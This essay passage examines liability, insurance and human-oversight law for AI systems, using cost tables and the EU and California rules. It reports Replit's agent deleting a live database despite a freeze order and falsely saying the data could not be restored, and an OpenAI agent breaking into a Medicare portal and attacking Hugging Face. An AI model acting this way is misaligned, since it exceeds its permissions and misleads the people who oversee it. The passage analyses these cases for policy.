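Without checks, errors in the background reports cost the company an average of $10 per report and applicants $50. Checks reduce these losses to $3 and $15, but each check costs the company $10. The next table shows what the company pays per report under different rules.

| Rule | Company's cost without checks | Company's cost with checks | Cheaper for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
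| It owes applicants nothing | $10 | $13 | No checks |
| It pays for every error | $60 | $28 | Checks |
| It pays only if it did not check | $60 | $13 | Checks |
| It owes for every error, but only 5% of applicants claim | $12.50 | $13.75 | No checks |
| An insurer pays all claims for a fixed $50 premium | $60 | $63 | No checks |
| An insurer charges $50 without checks and $15 with them | $60 | $28 | Checks |

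Liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, makes the company check here even if it covers only a small part of the harm. Each check would have to save the company another $3 to be worthwhile, and it does once the company has to pay about 9% of what applicants lose.

Lawyers call the second rule in the table strict liability. The third resembles negligence, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. By that standard, the company should make the checks. But once it does, applicants have no claim for the errors the checkers miss, and they still lose $15 per report. Under strict liability, the company pays for those errors as well. This gives it a reason to stop writing reports that do more harm than good, but if courts award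 more than people have lost, the company may also stop writing useful ones.

Both rules depend on people knowing that a system harmed them. An applicant who never sees her report can't sue over it, and if she does see it, a lawyer may cost more than the $2,500 she lost. Liability also does little to restrain a firm that can't pay. A start-up worth $2 million that causes $50 million of harm can lose only its $2 million, so liability gives it no financial reason to consider the other $48 million.

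### What insurers exclude and cover

Insurance can cover damages that a firm can't pay, but it can also remove the firm's reason to be careful. If the premium is the same whether or not the company checks its reports, the company saves $3 per report by not checking, just as it did without liability. An insurer can restore that reason by offering a discount for checks, which makes it a kind of private regulator.

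The insurer needs to know the error rate and the catch rate to set that discount, and a new model can change both within weeks. Claims may also arrive together, unlike claims for house fires, which an insurer can expect to be mostly unrelated. If 5,000 clients run the same model and it misreads a new rule, all of them could claim in the same month.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The clauses come from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for the industry. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professional firms. It excludes claims connected with almost any use of AI. These exclusions are optional, so two similar firms may have quite different cover.

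Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy that covers firms against claims over an AI tool's mistakes. It pays when the tool performs worse than the insurer expected at the start, for example if a chatbot's share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. The firm still bears the losses from the 5% of answers that were expected to be wrong. Those errors may well cost it more than a decline in performance would, which matters when it decides whether to check the tool's answers.

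Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to sell this protection themselves, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". For instance, a supplier would charge for correct refund decisions and pay for wrong ones. This would put the cost on the company best able to improve the system. It would also show how reliable the supplier thinks its system is, since nobody can profitably guarantee a system that fails too often. But the guarantee would normally protect the customer who bought it, so the rejected applicant would still need her own claim.

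### What a duty to check does badly

A law can also require the company to check. This protects people who would never sue and applies before anyone has lost a flat. But legislators can require a check more easily than they can require a good one. In a test of approvals in Claude Code, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the company's checkers did no better, a $10 check would prevent only about $8 of losses to everybody combined.

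A fixed duty can also stay in force after it stops being useful. If a better model cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.4%, even a check that catches 70% of errors prevents only $8.40 of losses. Legislators could avoid both problems by limiting the error rate in finished reports and letting the company decide how to stay below the limit. An independent party would then have to measure that rate, because the company would gain by reporting a low one.

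### Two failures and who bore the cost

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was running a 12-day experiment with Replit's AI agent, which builds software. The agent deleted data from his live database, although he had told it to make no more changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he restored it by hand.

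Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". NDTV (2025) reports that he promised to refund Lemkin and investigate the cause. Replit also began separating customers' live databases from development databases, improved its recovery tools and started building a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

Lemkin lost mainly time, and Replit paid for the refund and the repairs to its product. If the data had been lost for good, a refund would probably have covered very little of the loss, because the price of a tool has little to do with the value of the customer's data. Masad was responding to a public post by a well-known customer, so other customers may get less help.

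In the second incident, the people affected had not chosen to use the agent. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. It gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The information the agent accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

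The government did not notice the breach. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) summarises documents tabled in parliament that show how long the government took to find out.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
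| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been informed |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach |

OpenAI told the government about the breach 83 days after it happened and at least 29 days after recording it. The company later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. The portal's owner also failed to detect the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

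The Australian public presumably paid for most of the response. The government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation with help from its signals intelligence agency, and arranged to move the portal's data to a better-protected site. Some of this work was overdue, since the portal was old and had a weakness that anyone might have found.

OpenAI had large costs too. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing its agents' activity, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026). Only part of that sum concerns Australia, because it also covers other incidents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Still, review costs and damage to its reputation can hurt a company badly even if it pays no compensation. This harm depends on the incident becoming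 known, and in this case OpenAI found and reported it. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that such reports were voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring them, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

The Australian Federal Police had not opened a criminal investigation by November, saying it had received no formal report of a crime. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. AI companies would have to report incidents quickly and allow independent checks of their models, and a new regulator could impose penalties. The review also suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" for companies that don't take reasonable steps to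 stop their models from causing harm. As with negligence, courts would decide which steps were reasonable.

Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor, so the incident is weak evidence about how much damage agents do. It is good evidence, though, that outsiders may not learn of a failure unless the firm responsible tells them, and liability can't work until they know about it.

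### The rules on human oversight

Few laws require a person to check an AI system's output, and those that do mostly concern decisions that can seriously affect someone's life.

| Rule | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Organisations that make significant decisions about people | Since May 2018 |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Companies that supply high-risk AI systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
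| California's SB 947 | Employers that discipline or dismiss staff | July 2027 |
| Illinois's audit requirement | Large AI developers | From 2028 |

#### Europe

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan would normally count, while an $80 refund probably would not. An organisation can still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

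Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a word that could let an organisation escape the rule by having a clerk approve decisions without reviewing them. To prevent this, European data protection authorities state in their guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture doesn't count. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, even though they make the final choice.

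The right to contest a decision can also direct human reviewers to the cases that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a bank's system refuses 10,000 loans and 200 of the refusals are wrong. If half of the people wrongly refused ask for a review, along with 5% of the others, reviewers receive 590 cases, of which 100 are errors. That is about 17%, compared with 2% of all refusals. But reviews on request don't help the other 100 people wrongly refused, who may not know their rights or have time to use them. They also don't catch loans that the bank should have refused, because applicants don't contest approvals.

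Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and must be aware of automation bias. These requirements are close to the four conditions that Passi and Singh set out. The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output, so a human on the loop can be enough. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

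A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 14 shows what the EU expects but is not legally binding.

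#### The United States

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. The law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline an employee. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the result. The employer must also tell the employee that it used the system and whom to contact, and must describe the data about her if she asks.

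National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that reads timecards and reports that an employee is often absent. If a reviewer finds in her file that she was on protected leave, the employer can't use the system's result. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), reviewers may use either the information behind the result or other information, such as personnel records. So a reviewer who looked only at the same timecards could confirm the absences and miss the leave. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) says that reviewers must bring their own evidence, which seems too strong.

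Much may also depend on the word "primarily". An employer could say that a manager made the decision and that the system's report was only one of several things she considered. On that account, the employer would not have to corroborate the report or notify the employee, and the employee would find it hard to disprove.

The law covers less than the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, which also applied to hiring, promotions and independent contractors. Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom objected that the earlier bill would have required notices even from firms using harmless tools, and that state privacy regulations already covered some of the same ground. His objection to the notices has some force, since a notice about every scheduling program would make the important ones easy to miss. But the narrower law leaves out hiring,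 where rejected applicants usually know much less about the reasons for the decision than employees who are losing their jobs.

Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. The audits cover the company that makes the model rather than individual decisions. They are better suited to a case like the Medicare breach, in which the developer was running the agent, than to one in which an employer's managers approve everything the system recommends.

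### Who takes the blame

Requiring a person to check a system also creates someone to blame when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this and developed it in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the nearest person can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, public attention centred on the mistakes of the operators or pilots and much less on the systems they had been given.

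A test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the safety driver behind the wheel pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. American accident investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. People predictably stop paying attention when their job is to watch a car drive itself, and the investigators also criticised Uber for poor safety management and for doing too little about drivers' complacency.

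The person blamed for a failure isn't always the one who pays for it. In many countries employers must pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work, and Uber settled with the victim's family. An employee who approves a bad decision is more likely to lose her job or professional reputation than to pay damages. Someone who uses an agent on her own behalf has no employer to pay for her. Passi and Singh point out that OpenAI told users "you're always in control" when it announced ChatGPT's agent mode. They argue that such promises make users responsible for failures they often can't foresee or prevent.

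Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, objects to oversight rules more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argues that most of them rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people can't do reliably. The rules also let an agency defend a flawed system by pointing out that an official reviews every decision. When the system fails, the official takes the blame instead of the agency that bought it or the company that built it.

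The experiments with radiologists and other reviewers support the first part of Green's argument, at least for reviewers who see the same information as the system. The second part is harder to test. It would require evidence that agencies would have rejected the systems they adopted if no review had been promised, and some agencies might have used them anyway.

One reply is that laws can require better oversight. The AI Act does more than require a human in the loop, since it mentions automation bias and requires overseers to have training and authority. But a trained reviewer who knows about the bias can still miss most errors, and Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Appeals are a stronger reply, because a person who knows that a decision about her is wrong can supply information that neither the system nor its reviewer had.

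Green proposes moving oversight from individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human review works. The public could then examine that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. If the evidence showed that reviewers missed most errors, the agency could no longer present them as a safeguard.

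Passi and Singh propose dividing responsibility between the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. Builders would make it easier to trace how an agent reached its result. Organisations would secure the right to see incident records, arrange independent reviews and set up clear procedures for reporting failures. Oversight would also continue as other departments came to rely on the agent's work, instead of ending with the person who assigned the task.

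Institutions can fail too. An auditor may go easy on a client who pays her, and a public review can become as perfunctory as a clerk's approval. Institutions also need qualified staff. After Australia announced its regulator, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would test the models and how anyone would know the testers were capable of it. Green's proposal is for governments, and requiring democratic approval for every refund system would cost far more than it saved.

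A lighter version could work for the company that writes background reports. Before launching the system, it would add known errors to ordinary reports and show a regulator how many its checkers caught. The regulator would repeat the test after each major model change. If the checkers caught too few, the company would have to improve the system or the checks, and it would compensate applicants for the errors that got through. Checkers would be responsible only for their own carelessness, such as approving reports without opening them.
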